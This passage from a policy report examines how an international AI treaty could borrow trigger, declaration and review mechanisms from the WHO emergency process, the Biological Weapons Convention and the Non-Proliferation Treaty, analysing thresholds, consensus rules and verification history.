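A **hybrid trigger** uses a number to force a decision by a deadline but leaves the choice of action to judgement. The asteroid rule works much like this, although it sets no deadline. When the chance of impact passed 1%, a notification went out and experts met promptly, but they were free to decide to do nothing yet. For AI, a treaty could require its council to meet within 14 days if any model passed an agreed time horizon, and to vote within 30 days on whether to send inspectors.

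This arrangement uses each form of wording where it is stronger. Governments cannot ignore the threshold or spend months debating whether to meet, and a badly chosen number causes an unnecessary meeting instead of an unnecessary penalty. Because a false alarm costs less, states can accept a lower threshold. If a needless meeting costs state A $5 million and the meeting could prevent the same harm as before, A's threshold falls from 10% to about 0.6%, so it could accept the 1% that B wants.

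A hybrid trigger should also include a second way to call a meeting. If the council can meet only when an indicator passes a set number, it will not meet about a danger that nobody thought to measure, just as the asteroid rule did not cover debris from the Moon. A treaty could let a scientific panel, or perhaps any five states, call a meeting on the vague ground of "serious risk", since misusing this right would waste a week at worst.

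Requiring a meeting doesn't guarantee a decision. If A and B must both agree before inspectors go in, and each independently has a 60% chance of voting yes, the chance of an inspection is only 36%. It could be lower in a real crisis, since the state whose developer is under suspicion has the most reason to vote no. Delegates can also meet the deadline by asking for another report. If this happens several times, the meetings become routine and crossing the threshold no longer alarms anyone.

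The main remedy is a **default rule**, which sets what happens if the council cannot agree or does not act in time. If inspection goes ahead unless both A and B vote to stop it, the same 60% chance that each state supports inspection leads to inspection 84% of the time, even though neither state has changed its mind. A default is much harder to negotiate than a meeting because passing the number can now lead to inspection without A's consent. A false alarm then costs A $100 million again, and A will go back to asking for 10%.

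States could settle this with two thresholds, as the asteroid network did with its 1% and 10%. If the indicator reached the lower threshold, they would have to meet. If it reached the higher one, an inspection would start unless they voted to stop it. Between the two, the council could still do nothing, but it would have to vote in public and publish its reasons. Governments that wanted to act would have time to prepare before the indicator reached the higher threshold.

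## Deciding who declares that a trigger is met: the WHO emergency process

If two governments must both approve an inspection, it may never happen. A treaty can avoid this by letting one official decide, as the International Health Regulations do for disease outbreaks. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, decides whether an outbreak is a **public health emergency of international concern** (PHEIC), WHO's formal alert to the world. An expert committee advises the Director-General and the affected country can argue its case, but neither can veto the decision.

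The Regulations bind almost every country. States rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and amended them in 2024. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amendments, which took effect in September 2025.

### What a government must report

David Heymann of Chatham House recalled in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit*, a record of a 2022 conference, that the Regulations used to cover only a few named diseases and that some governments kept quiet about outbreaks to protect their economies. The 2005 version covers any event that could become an international health emergency, including chemical and radioactive leaks, so it would also cover an outbreak that someone caused with the help of AI.

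When officials detect an event, they follow a flow chart in Annex 2. They must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype. For Ebola, cholera, yellow fever and several other diseases, and for any other event that might matter internationally, they answer four questions. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event.

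The list of always-notifiable diseases applies the same questions in advance. Annex 2 treats any case of smallpox as unusual and potentially serious, so two of the answers are already yes. The questions are meant for events that aren't on the list. In 2024 states added a specific mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the questions on 175 past events. One investigator answered them using only the information available at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

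| Question in Annex 2 | How often the investigator's answer matched the experts' |
|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | 50% |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | 58% |
| Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally? | 81% |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | 96% |

The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events that turned out to matter, but also 80 of the 129 that did not, so nearly two in three notifications would have been false alarms. Edelstein and colleagues considered this worthwhile as long as governments send few notifications, because missing a dangerous outbreak is much worse than reading an unnecessary report. Real officials use their judgement, so they report less than a strict reading of the questions would require.

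The test covered only infectious diseases, so the percentages won't apply to AI. But drafters can still use the difference between the questions. People struggled to predict whether an event would prove serious, and did much better at predicting whether it would cross a border. An AI version could include questions about whether people in other countries use the same model, or whether the developer needs outside help to contain the problem. After the West African Ebola epidemic, *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* argued that a need for outside help should become a primary condition for declaring an emergency, since a threat may not show up in case counts before it grows.

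The 24-hour deadline runs from the assessment rather than the event, so countries have more time than it suggests. They must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a government that used both periods in full would take three days after the report reached its national health authorities. Ministers may also be involved. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, Britain's notifying office first seeks approval from the health ministry, even for a disease on the list.

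*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* covered the offices that send these notifications, and 76% said they based their decisions mostly or completely on Annex 2. Only 5% said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. One gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". The true share could be higher, since officials have little reason to admit that they chose not to notify.

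WHO can also act on information that reaches it by other routes. It must then offer to help the government assess the event. If the government refuses, WHO should share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough. Until the 2024 amendments, the text said only that WHO "may" do this. The Regulations call this stage "verification", but it is much weaker than verification in arms control because WHO cannot send a team without the government's consent.

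### How the Director-General decides

A PHEIC has three elements:

1. The event is extraordinary.
2. It endangers public health in other states because disease could spread across borders.
3. It may need a coordinated international response.

Article 12 gives the decision to the Director-General, who weighs the information from the affected state, the scientific evidence and the risks to health, travel and trade. A Director-General who thinks a PHEIC is under way must consult that state. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee for advice on which recommendations to issue. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency, but the Director-General still decides. The state can present its views to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting.

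The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts and should include at least one nominated by the affected state. The committee for COVID-19 had 15 members (Jee 2020, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*). After the meeting, the Director-General must send every state the decision, the committee's views and the names of its members.

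Since September 2025 there has also been a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC that comes from a communicable disease and meets four further conditions:

1. The disease has spread widely to and within multiple states, or there is a high risk that it will.
2. It is overwhelming health systems in those states, or there is a high risk that it will.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or there is a high risk that it will.
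4. It needs rapid, fair and stronger international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The words "high risk" allow the Director-General to declare a pandemic emergency before the worst has happened. The effect of the higher tier is less clear. Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci (2025) explain in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* that it responds to a concern that WHO had no authority to declare a pandemic. They think it could have substantial legal consequences under a separate pandemic agreement, such as for sharing virus samples and the resulting benefits, but describe this as largely uncertain.

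### What a declaration does

After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers, isolating patients and moving goods. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. WHO must also work to give countries fair access to vaccines, medicines and equipment, and it can offer to send experts.

The recommendations are not binding, and states did not comply with them in past emergencies, according to Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020). A declaration gives WHO no power to inspect a laboratory, demand records or punish a government. The 2024 amendments created a committee of all member states to help implement the Regulations, but its terms describe it as "non-adversarial, non-punitive".

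A declaration still has practical value. Jee, who sat on the COVID-19 committee, writes that one purpose of that declaration was to warn countries with weak health systems to prepare quickly. A declaration can also help raise money and speed up research on treatments. Among the consequences that an AI treaty might use, however, it would be one of the mildest, along with notification and consultation.

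### Four outbreaks

The division of work between the committee and the Director-General has changed considerably in practice.

| Outbreak | Committee's advice | Director-General's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | Declare, at its first meeting in August | Declared, more than four months after WHO announced the outbreak |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Too early on 23 January; declare on 30 January | Followed the advice both times |
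| Mpox, 2022 | Against at the first meeting; no consensus at the second | Declared after the second meeting |
| Ebola in Central Africa, May 2026 | Agreed two days after the declaration | Declared before convening the committee |

In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the long delay came before the committee met. WHO published its notification of the outbreak on 23 March, and the committee first met on 6 August, 136 days later. By then Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone had all reported cases. The epidemic eventually infected about 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) records that critics blamed WHO for waiting. Only the Director-General can convene the committee, so a better committee would not have shortened the delay, but a rule requiring a meeting once a certain number of countries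 had reported cases might have.

In January 2020 the committee met promptly but lacked evidence. On the first day it had too little data from China to reach a view, and on the second its members were almost evenly divided. A week later there were significantly more cases in other countries, and the committee changed its advice. This is the most relevant of the four cases for AI because a powerful state held most of the early evidence, and the experts could do little until signs of the danger appeared elsewhere.

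The mpox declaration was the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee, according to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025). Committee members had noted that few patients were severely ill but that the disease was spreading in countries with no previous outbreaks. They disagreed about how the criteria applied. If the rules had required a consensus, there would have been no declaration.

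### The declaration of May 2026

The 2026 epidemic involves the Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. By 16 May, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri Province, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Uganda had confirmed two more cases in its capital, Kampala, both in people who had travelled from the DRC. On 17 May, the Director-General declared a PHEIC.

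There were so few confirmed cases that a trigger requiring even 50 would not have been met. The Director-General relied instead on signs that the outbreak was much larger than the confirmed count. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, people were dying in clusters across the province, at least four health workers had died, and the two patients in Kampala had no apparent link. WHO's statement addressed each PHEIC criterion. WHO also found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, but didn't explain which of the four conditions was missing.

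The Director-General told reporters three days later that this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). Article 12 allows this. The health ministers of both countries had been consulted and the need was urgent, and when the affected states agree that there is an emergency, the article requires the committee's advice only on which recommendations to make. The committee met on 19 May and endorsed both findings. Its advice led to formal recommendations on 22 May. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) lists them separately for the two affected countries, their neighbours and everyone else.

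Acting first raised the alarm about two days sooner. Two days matter in an epidemic, but they are few compared with the months lost in 2014 or the time the virus had already circulated undetected. The shortcut may also be unavailable when an AI body would want it most. If the DRC had denied that there was an emergency, Article 12 would have required the dispute to go through the committee's procedure.

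By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The Director-General extended the emergency the next day on the committee's advice. Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to the committee's August report, WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). These figures don't show whether the declaration helped, because nobody knows how the epidemic would have developed without it.

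WHO declared no emergency over another outbreak that month, of hantavirus on the cruise ship MV Hondius. By 13 May, 11 people had fallen ill and three had died. The early death rate, 27%, was close to the 33% in the Ebola outbreak. In *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) attribute the different outcome mainly to the fact that hantavirus rarely passes between people, so it was much less likely to cause a large epidemic. A trigger based on the death rate alone would have treated the two outbreaks alike.

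Craig and colleagues add that politics and memory influence WHO's decisions. The 2014 epidemic gave WHO strong reasons to act early on Ebola, and the disease carries an emotional weight that hantavirus does not. WHO used judgement to distinguish between two outbreaks with similar numbers, but that judgement also included considerations that the criteria do not mention.

### How consistently committees have applied the criteria

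Mullen and colleagues read all 66 statements that Emergency Committees had issued by early 2020, covering nine outbreaks. They found that committees often failed to explain which criteria an outbreak had met, and that they interpreted the same criterion differently across outbreaks.

In February 2016 the Zika committee recommended a PHEIC without mentioning international spread or the need for a coordinated response. Later that year the yellow fever committee described both a risk of international spread and a need for more international support, but recommended against a PHEIC. Swine flu and Zika were considered "extraordinary" partly because of gaps in knowledge about each virus. There were also large gaps in knowledge about the MERS coronavirus, but its committee met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never called the outbreak extraordinary.

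The strangest case is the Ebola outbreak that began in the DRC in 2018. At its third meeting, in June 2019, the committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and had spread to Uganda. It still advised against a declaration, partly because it didn't think formal recommendations would improve the response. A month later it changed its mind after a case in Goma, a Congolese city of two million people. Members also said the world was not paying enough attention.

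Both reasons are sensible, but neither is among the criteria. The criteria describe the outbreak, whereas the experts also considered whether declaring an emergency would help. If the drafters of an AI treaty want experts to consider that, they should write it into the criteria. Otherwise the experts will probably consider it anyway and present their conclusion as a finding about the danger.

Hemmat and colleagues extended the analysis to 101 statements, up to November 2023. In that period WHO declared seven emergencies: swine flu, polio, two Ebola outbreaks, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox. The researchers found the same inconsistency, but also some improvement. The average statement grew from about 1,000 words before COVID-19 to about 3,000 afterwards, and the mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria clearly. However, the committee did not go through them again when the mpox emergency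 ended in 2023.

Both studies used only the published statements, so the committees may have reasoned more consistently in private. That would do little to reassure a government deciding whether to trust the result. Mullen and colleagues recommend that committees list the evidence for and against each criterion and include experts in law. The WHO statement of May 2026 comes fairly close to following the first recommendation, at least for the PHEIC itself.

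WHO has become more open in other ways. It was reluctant to name the members of the swine flu committee, but the Regulations now require it to give every state the names of committee members. *From PHEIC to PHECs* reports that critics still question how WHO chooses members and how they deliberate. The article welcomes a separate alarm that Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, has created for its own continent. Similarly, if China or the United States distrusted a global AI alarm, either could set up a rival one with its allies.

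### The all-or-nothing alarm

The WHO Director-General can either declare a PHEIC or not, with nothing in between. In January 2020, the COVID-19 committee, whose members were split, complained of the "restrictive and binary nature" of this choice. The Director-General also publicly called for intermediate levels.

The 2024 amendments did not really solve this problem, because they added a level above the PHEIC rather than below it. A committee that thinks an outbreak is worrying but not yet an emergency must still give a formal answer of no, which the public can take as reassurance.

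An AI treaty could include a lower tier of alert from the start. Under the error-cost formula, an official might privately warn governments at a probability of 2% or 3%, but might need a probability of 20% to declare a public emergency. The official could then respond to early evidence without having to exaggerate it.

More tiers would also give governments more to argue about. Each tier needs its own consequence, or moving between tiers will change only the label. The pandemic emergency tier already partly has this weakness, since its effects depend largely on an agreement outside the Regulations.

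An emergency declaration can also last too long. WHO declared an emergency over polio in 2014, and it was still in force when Hemmat and colleagues ended their review more than nine years later. The committee's reasons included a fear of complacency when the world was close to eradicating the disease. But people eventually stop paying attention to an emergency that never ends. WHO's temporary recommendations expire by default, and an AI treaty could make the emergency itself expire by default too.

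### The cost to states that report

A country that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and exports if other governments close their borders. WHO advised against border closures and trade restrictions in May 2026, and the Director-General publicly thanked the DRC and Uganda for their "frankness". But WHO cannot stop a frightened government from imposing restrictions, so a country has to weigh reporting honestly against a loss that may be very large.

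A simple model helps to show what would change its decision. Let C be the loss from other countries' restrictions, H the value of the help it receives for reporting, P the extra penalty for concealment, and q the chance that others will discover the outbreak anyway. Reporting costs the country C − H, while hiding the outbreak costs it q(C + P) on average. Reporting is therefore the cheaper choice when

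q > (C − H) / (C + P)

Suppose the restrictions would cost the country $100 million, help is worth $20 million and there is no penalty. The country gains from reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 80%. Adding a penalty of $100 million would lower this threshold to 40%, as would raising the value of the help to $60 million with no penalty. The model leaves out the harm the outbreak does while the government hides it, which is a further reason to report.

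An AI body could therefore encourage reporting even without the power to punish. It could offer engineers to help contain a runaway system, keep trade secrets confidential and discourage other states from banning the developer's products. It could also raise q by accepting reports from employees and researchers. Offers of help would be a much weaker incentive for the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI expertise, than for the DRC, which needs laboratories and doctors.

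### What an AI body could copy

Annex 2 would transfer well to AI. The parties could list a few events that developers and governments must always report, such as the theft of a dangerous model or a loss of control, and use a short set of questions to decide whether other events must be reported. Annex 2 requires notification if the answer to any two of its four questions is yes, and a threshold this low suits notification. The deadline should run from when the developer discovers the event, so that nobody can gain time by assessing it slowly.

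The 48-hour consultation is also worth copying. The affected state can use it to correct mistakes and add evidence, but not to block a decision. If a government refused to cooperate, the AI body could warn the other parties, as WHO can. That power requires no inspectors and no new law in that country.

The most useful part of the WHO process may be that it separates advice from decision. Experts can report that they are divided, as they did over mpox, and an official can still decide. That official has to take responsibility for the decision and can't attribute it to the science. Heath, who studied WHO's handling of Ebola and swine flu, includes "forced dissent" among the design principles for such emergencies. An AI treaty could require the committee to publish its minority view along with its advice, so that an official who departed from the majority would have to answer the arguments on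 both sides.

No existing AI body has an official who could do this job. The UN's scientific panel could supply the experts, but states would have to create the post and agree on who fills it. They should also let someone else convene the committee if the official does not, because otherwise the failure of 2014 could easily happen again.

### What it could not copy

Health officials can often find an outbreak without the help of the country where it began. Uganda identified the two cases in Kampala with its own doctors and laboratories, and anyone with a sample can test for a virus. But if an AI model behaves dangerously inside a company's data centre, neighbouring countries will have no equivalent of a patient to examine. An AI official with the same powers as the Director-General would often have much less evidence to act on.

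The affected states would also be different. In May 2026 the DRC and Uganda agreed with the Director-General and needed international support. An AI emergency would probably begin in the United States or China, which could ignore the official, withhold evidence and cut the body's funding. WHO's experience with China in January 2020 shows how hard it is to judge a danger under those conditions.

States probably tolerate the Director-General's independence because a declaration requires so little of them. If a declaration also opened their laboratories to foreign inspectors, many would demand a veto or a much weaker official. An AI treaty that let one person order inspections would face the same resistance, which is the biggest obstacle to applying the WHO process to AI.

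A treaty could instead limit what the official's declaration does. The declaration could require developers to preserve their records and the affected state to answer questions. Like the number in a hybrid trigger, it could also force the council to meet by a deadline. The official could then make the declaration without anyone's permission, while the decision to inspect stayed with the council and its default rule.

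## Using scheduled review conferences to decide on stronger powers

A treaty can also bring governments together on a fixed date, without waiting for an official or an indicator to trigger the meeting. Many arms control treaties provide for a **review conference**, a scheduled meeting where the parties examine how the treaty is working and may agree to strengthen it.

A calendar trigger has advantages over one based on evidence. Nobody can dispute that the date has arrived, and no government has to accuse another to get a meeting. A developer can't prevent the meeting by keeping its model just below a threshold. The parties can also discuss slow changes that no single indicator picked up.

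But worrying evidence may appear at any time. If it arrives at a random moment between five-yearly reviews, states will wait two and a half years on average for the next one. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026, AI time horizons would grow about 320-fold during that wait, from 27 hours to more than four years of full-time human work. Reviews can also be delayed. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had agreed to hold their ninth review by 2021, but the pandemic delayed it until late 2022, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022).

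Scheduling a review conference guarantees only that states will discuss stronger powers. The conference can set up expert groups, open negotiations, approve a budget and schedule the next meeting, but it generally cannot impose new legal duties on a state that doesn't accept them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the closest precedent for AI because its parties have tried to add verification to a treaty that had none.

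### The expert study of biological verification

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) explains that the convention relied on states to police themselves. A government that suspected another could ask for consultations or take its evidence to the UN Security Council. Early review conferences added voluntary declarations about biological work, but these had limited success.

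At the 1991 review, the United States blocked proposals to negotiate a verification agreement, arguing that no international system could verify compliance. As a compromise, it accepted a study by government experts, who would consider verification only "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group, known as VEREX, held four sessions in 1992 and 1993.

VEREX's *Report* (1993) examined 21 possible measures and five combinations of them. Some measures, such as satellite surveillance and monitoring scientific publications, could be carried out from a distance, while others, including interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring, required access to a site. The experts considered how much each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost and whether it would expose trade secrets.

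They concluded that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but that some would strengthen the Convention, and that certain combinations could reveal more than the same measures used separately. Three countries had also run two trial inspections, one at a large vaccine facility and one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. They reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets.

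Ward calls the experts' results vague and inconclusive. The mandate made this likely, because the experts had to adopt their report by consensus and nobody had asked them how much verification would be enough. But the 1991 decision also let a majority of the parties call a conference to consider the report, so no single state could prevent one. The conference met in September 1994, two years before the next scheduled review. An AI agreement could include the same majority rule.

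### Why the protocol talks collapsed

American policy had changed by then. Bill Clinton's administration also doubted that anyone could fully verify the ban, but it thought greater openness would help deter violations. The 1994 conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the Convention.

The conference was the first opportunity to combine political considerations with the technical assessment, according to the United Nations' *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole*. Politics heavily shaped the mandate. Every state had to agree to it, so Russia could insist on including definitions, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of developing countries, could insist on including trade and scientific cooperation. The mandate also called for compliance measures that were reliable but "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby,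 2025).

These items gave several states a reason to hold up the talks. Russia proposed threshold quantities of dangerous agents, below which a facility would count as compliant. Ward suspected that Russia wanted to protect a secret weapons programme, and pointed out that a few kilograms of some agents could sicken or kill thousands of people. Russia also wanted to let only the Security Council, where it has a veto, authorise investigations of suspected violations. Iran, China, India and Pakistan sought to abolish the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on sensitive exports. Western governments disagreed among themselves about how many facilities states should declare and how large the inspecting organisation should be.

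In March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text to replace a 343-page draft full of disputed passages. China, Iran, Pakistan and others responded in May that wide differences remained and asked to return to the old draft. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the compromise and said that changes could not make it acceptable.

USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives the reasons. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, so no list could be complete. Most visits would be to countries unlikely to be cheating. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce complete or accurate information, and that the proposed visits would put company secrets and the American biodefence programme at risk.

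This argument is compatible with the VEREX findings. The experts had found that some measures could help, but the United States wanted measures that could expose or deter cheating. The parties had never agreed on a standard for deciding whether the available methods were good enough. A mandate for AI should set one, such as the ability to detect a training run above a certain size within 30 days. Mahley's point about the number of facilities applies less to AI at present, because the largest data centres are far fewer and easier to find than biological laboratories. It would apply more if developers learned to train dangerous models on small amounts of hardware.

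People who followed the talks disagree about who was to blame. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* cites an official in Geneva who said the United States was the only country at the July session that did not support the protocol. Elisa Harris, who coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council, said his administration would have embraced it. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until early 2001, argues that the talks would have failed anyway, because Russia, Iran and others would have held out for concessions that damaged the Convention. The May statement supports Ward's view that the parties were far apart. But negotiators sometimes drop their demands in the last few days, and because of the American rejection, nobody found out whether these negotiators would have.

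After the rejection, delegates could not agree on a report on their work because they disagreed over whether it should blame the United States. At the review conference that winter, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group. The Arms Control Association reported that no other country was in favour. Meier's *Bare-Bones Multilateralism at the BWC* reports that most other parties, including close American allies, thought the talks should continue. The chairman suspended the conference for a year to avoid outright failure, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. The United States could not abolish the group because of the consensus rule, which had also stopped the group from finishing its work. The group's mandate still exists, although it has not met since August 2001.

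### The second attempt, from 2022

UNIDIR's *What's Next?* notes that the parties largely avoided the subject of verification for the next two decades. In December 2022, their ninth review conference created a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and may consider "possible legally-binding measures".

The parties agreed on little else, though they did add one member of staff to the Convention's small support office. On the last day, the president asked whether they could accept a draft that reviewed the treaty article by article. Russia refused, and the president removed it from the final document. Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings from the conference hall, describes the outcome in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) as "consensus by deletion" and "consensus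 by deferral".

The new working group has 15 days of meetings a year and must also decide everything by consensus. At its August 2026 session, the chair expected delegations to quickly give formal agreement to the parts of the draft report they had agreed informally. But one delegation objected to the first such passage, and others then objected to passages they had accepted in informal talks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had objected at recent sessions, and that the United States now questioned the words "legally-binding".

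By the end of the week, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the report's text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure makes the report look closer to completion than it was, because the agreed passages bind nobody unless the parties accept the whole report, and the remaining disputes included some of the oldest, such as export controls.

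The last session opened on 7 December 2026 and had five days to finish. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Agreement would not put inspectors into laboratories; on verification, the August draft proposed another working group, and delegates were still arguing over whether the arrangements it discussed could be legally binding. The tenth review, due in 2027, would have to approve the report, and the chair warned that parts of it might not take effect until the eleventh in 2032 unless the parties found a quicker way. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review, said that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

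The scheduled review helped revive the subject of verification after 21 years, because governments could raise it there. But 35 years after the United States accepted the expert study, the Convention still has no inspectors.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Its non-nuclear members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and its five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Its 191 parties review it every five years, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The treaty already provides for inspections, so the reviews deal mainly with how well states are keeping their promises and what they should do next.

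The 1995 conference had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, a choice the treaty required after 25 years and left to a majority of the parties. The nuclear powers wanted it to be permanent, so the other states could ask for something in return. The conference made the treaty permanent without a vote. It also adopted a stronger review process, a set of principles on disarmament and non-proliferation, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

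The deadline worked in 1995 because the future of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on the decision and no single state could block that decision. States could use this leverage only once, because after they made the treaty permanent, a failed review no longer threatened its existence. They agreed on substantial documents at the 2000 and 2010 review conferences but not in 2005.

The next three reviews, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed document. States clashed over the Middle East in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022. Elbahtimy recalls in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that these disputes hid widespread disappointment with weak drafts. Settling the most visible dispute might therefore have produced a document with little in it.

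The final preparatory meeting for the 2026 NPT review conference ended in May 2025 without consensus on an agenda (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, 2025). The conference then met for four weeks in New York, where its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts. The final draft was modest and reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010. The United States insisted on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme, and the parties could not agree on the wording (Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026).

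Viet then asked them to agree at least on improving the review process. Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The conference had also tried new methods of drafting and negotiation, described in Bandarra's *No Consensus, Again* (2026), but they did not produce an agreement.

A failed review doesn't release any state from its obligations under the NPT, which remains in force. An AI agreement should have the same protection, or a state could weaken existing powers by making a review fail. Repeated failure still does damage. Viet called the third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime", and Kimball (2026) argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that states strongly support the treaty in speeches but follow through weakly.

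### The effect of consensus

Under consensus, a proposal passes only if no party objects, so it can fail even when every state is likely to accept it. Suppose ten states have strong views on a proposal, and each independently has a 90% chance of accepting it. The chance that all ten accept is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If a two-thirds majority were enough, at least seven would have to accept, and the chance of that is about 99%. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments don't decide independently. Allies often move together, and small states rarely want to object alone.

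Consensus also lets a state withhold its agreement until it gets something else. In negotiations on AI verification, China could demand easier access to advanced chips, and poorer countries could demand computing power. Some of these trades would be reasonable, because a state that accepts inspectors takes on a burden and may deserve something in return. But it is dangerous to write such demands into the mandate before agreeing on what they are worth. Governments did this in the BWC talks and were still fighting over the demands six years later.

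There is still a good argument for consensus. A majority cannot make the United States or China open its data centres, and an agreement without either country would leave out many of the most important developers. Consensus also protects states from obligations that others want to impose on them. During the protocol talks, Western governments resisted a proposal to let a body with a majority of developing countries decide what assistance they had to provide.

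An AI agreement could require consensus only for new obligations and let a majority put a question on the agenda, commission a study or call a meeting. Governments would find it harder to block a discussion, but each could still refuse to admit inspectors.

### The AI meetings of 2027

The second Global Dialogue on AI is scheduled for May 2027, and the review of the Global Digital Compact for that September. There is no AI treaty for governments to review, and the Compact is not legally binding, so neither meeting can give anyone a right of inspection. At most, they could realistically commission a study of verification or start negotiations on it. If governments cannot reach consensus on either step, the UN General Assembly can decide by vote, but a vote would not oblige the United States or China to take part.

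The co-chairs of the May meeting, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, still have to choose its themes and organise consultations, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Those consultations could easily produce common understandings as general as the points governments agreed on in Geneva.

Governments could make scheduled review conferences more useful by committing in May to a specific agenda item for September: whether the evidence justifies starting negotiations on verification. This would avoid the problem at the NPT's preparatory meeting, where governments could not agree on an agenda. The item should be a question that requires an answer, because governments could fill the time with prepared speeches under a broad heading such as "AI safety". Those that oppose negotiations should have to explain why in public. They could still refuse, and their real reason might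 be a dispute over chips or Taiwan.

They could also ask for an evidence report by 1 June. The UN's scientific panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, but its mandate doesn't require it to say whether any indicator has passed an agreed level. Governments would have to choose the indicators and levels first. The panel's members don't need government approval for what they write, so the panel could avoid the need for consensus that weakened the VEREX report and left the Ad Hoc Group with no report in 2001.

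Such a report would leave several political questions open, including how much danger is acceptable and how reliable verification has to be. The panel's findings would also go out of date quickly. At the current doubling time, time horizons would grow by almost 80% between 1 June and 1 September, so the panel should send governments a short update just before they meet.

Emergency sessions would deal with evidence that appears between scheduled meetings. With one Dialogue a year, governments might have to wait almost 12 months, long enough for time horizons to grow tenfold at the present rate. If the panel or a set number of states could call a session within 14 days, time horizons would grow by about 9% during the wait. The deadline is essential because the BWC parties could call a conference early, but a year still passed between the VEREX report and the meeting to discuss it.

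An emergency session would bring together the same governments under the same voting rules. Fresher evidence, public attention and a recorded vote could make it harder for a state to block action, but they would not guarantee a decision.

A review conference would work more like a trigger if governments attached a consequence to its date, as the NPT did in 1995. For example, an AI agreement could expire after five years unless a majority renewed it. That would be risky, since states that disliked verification could let the agreement lapse. The NPT's deadline was safer because most parties wanted to keep the treaty. A better design for AI would keep existing powers in place and have a stronger step take effect on the review date unless enough states voted to postpone it.

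## Writing amendment clauses that allow fast legal change

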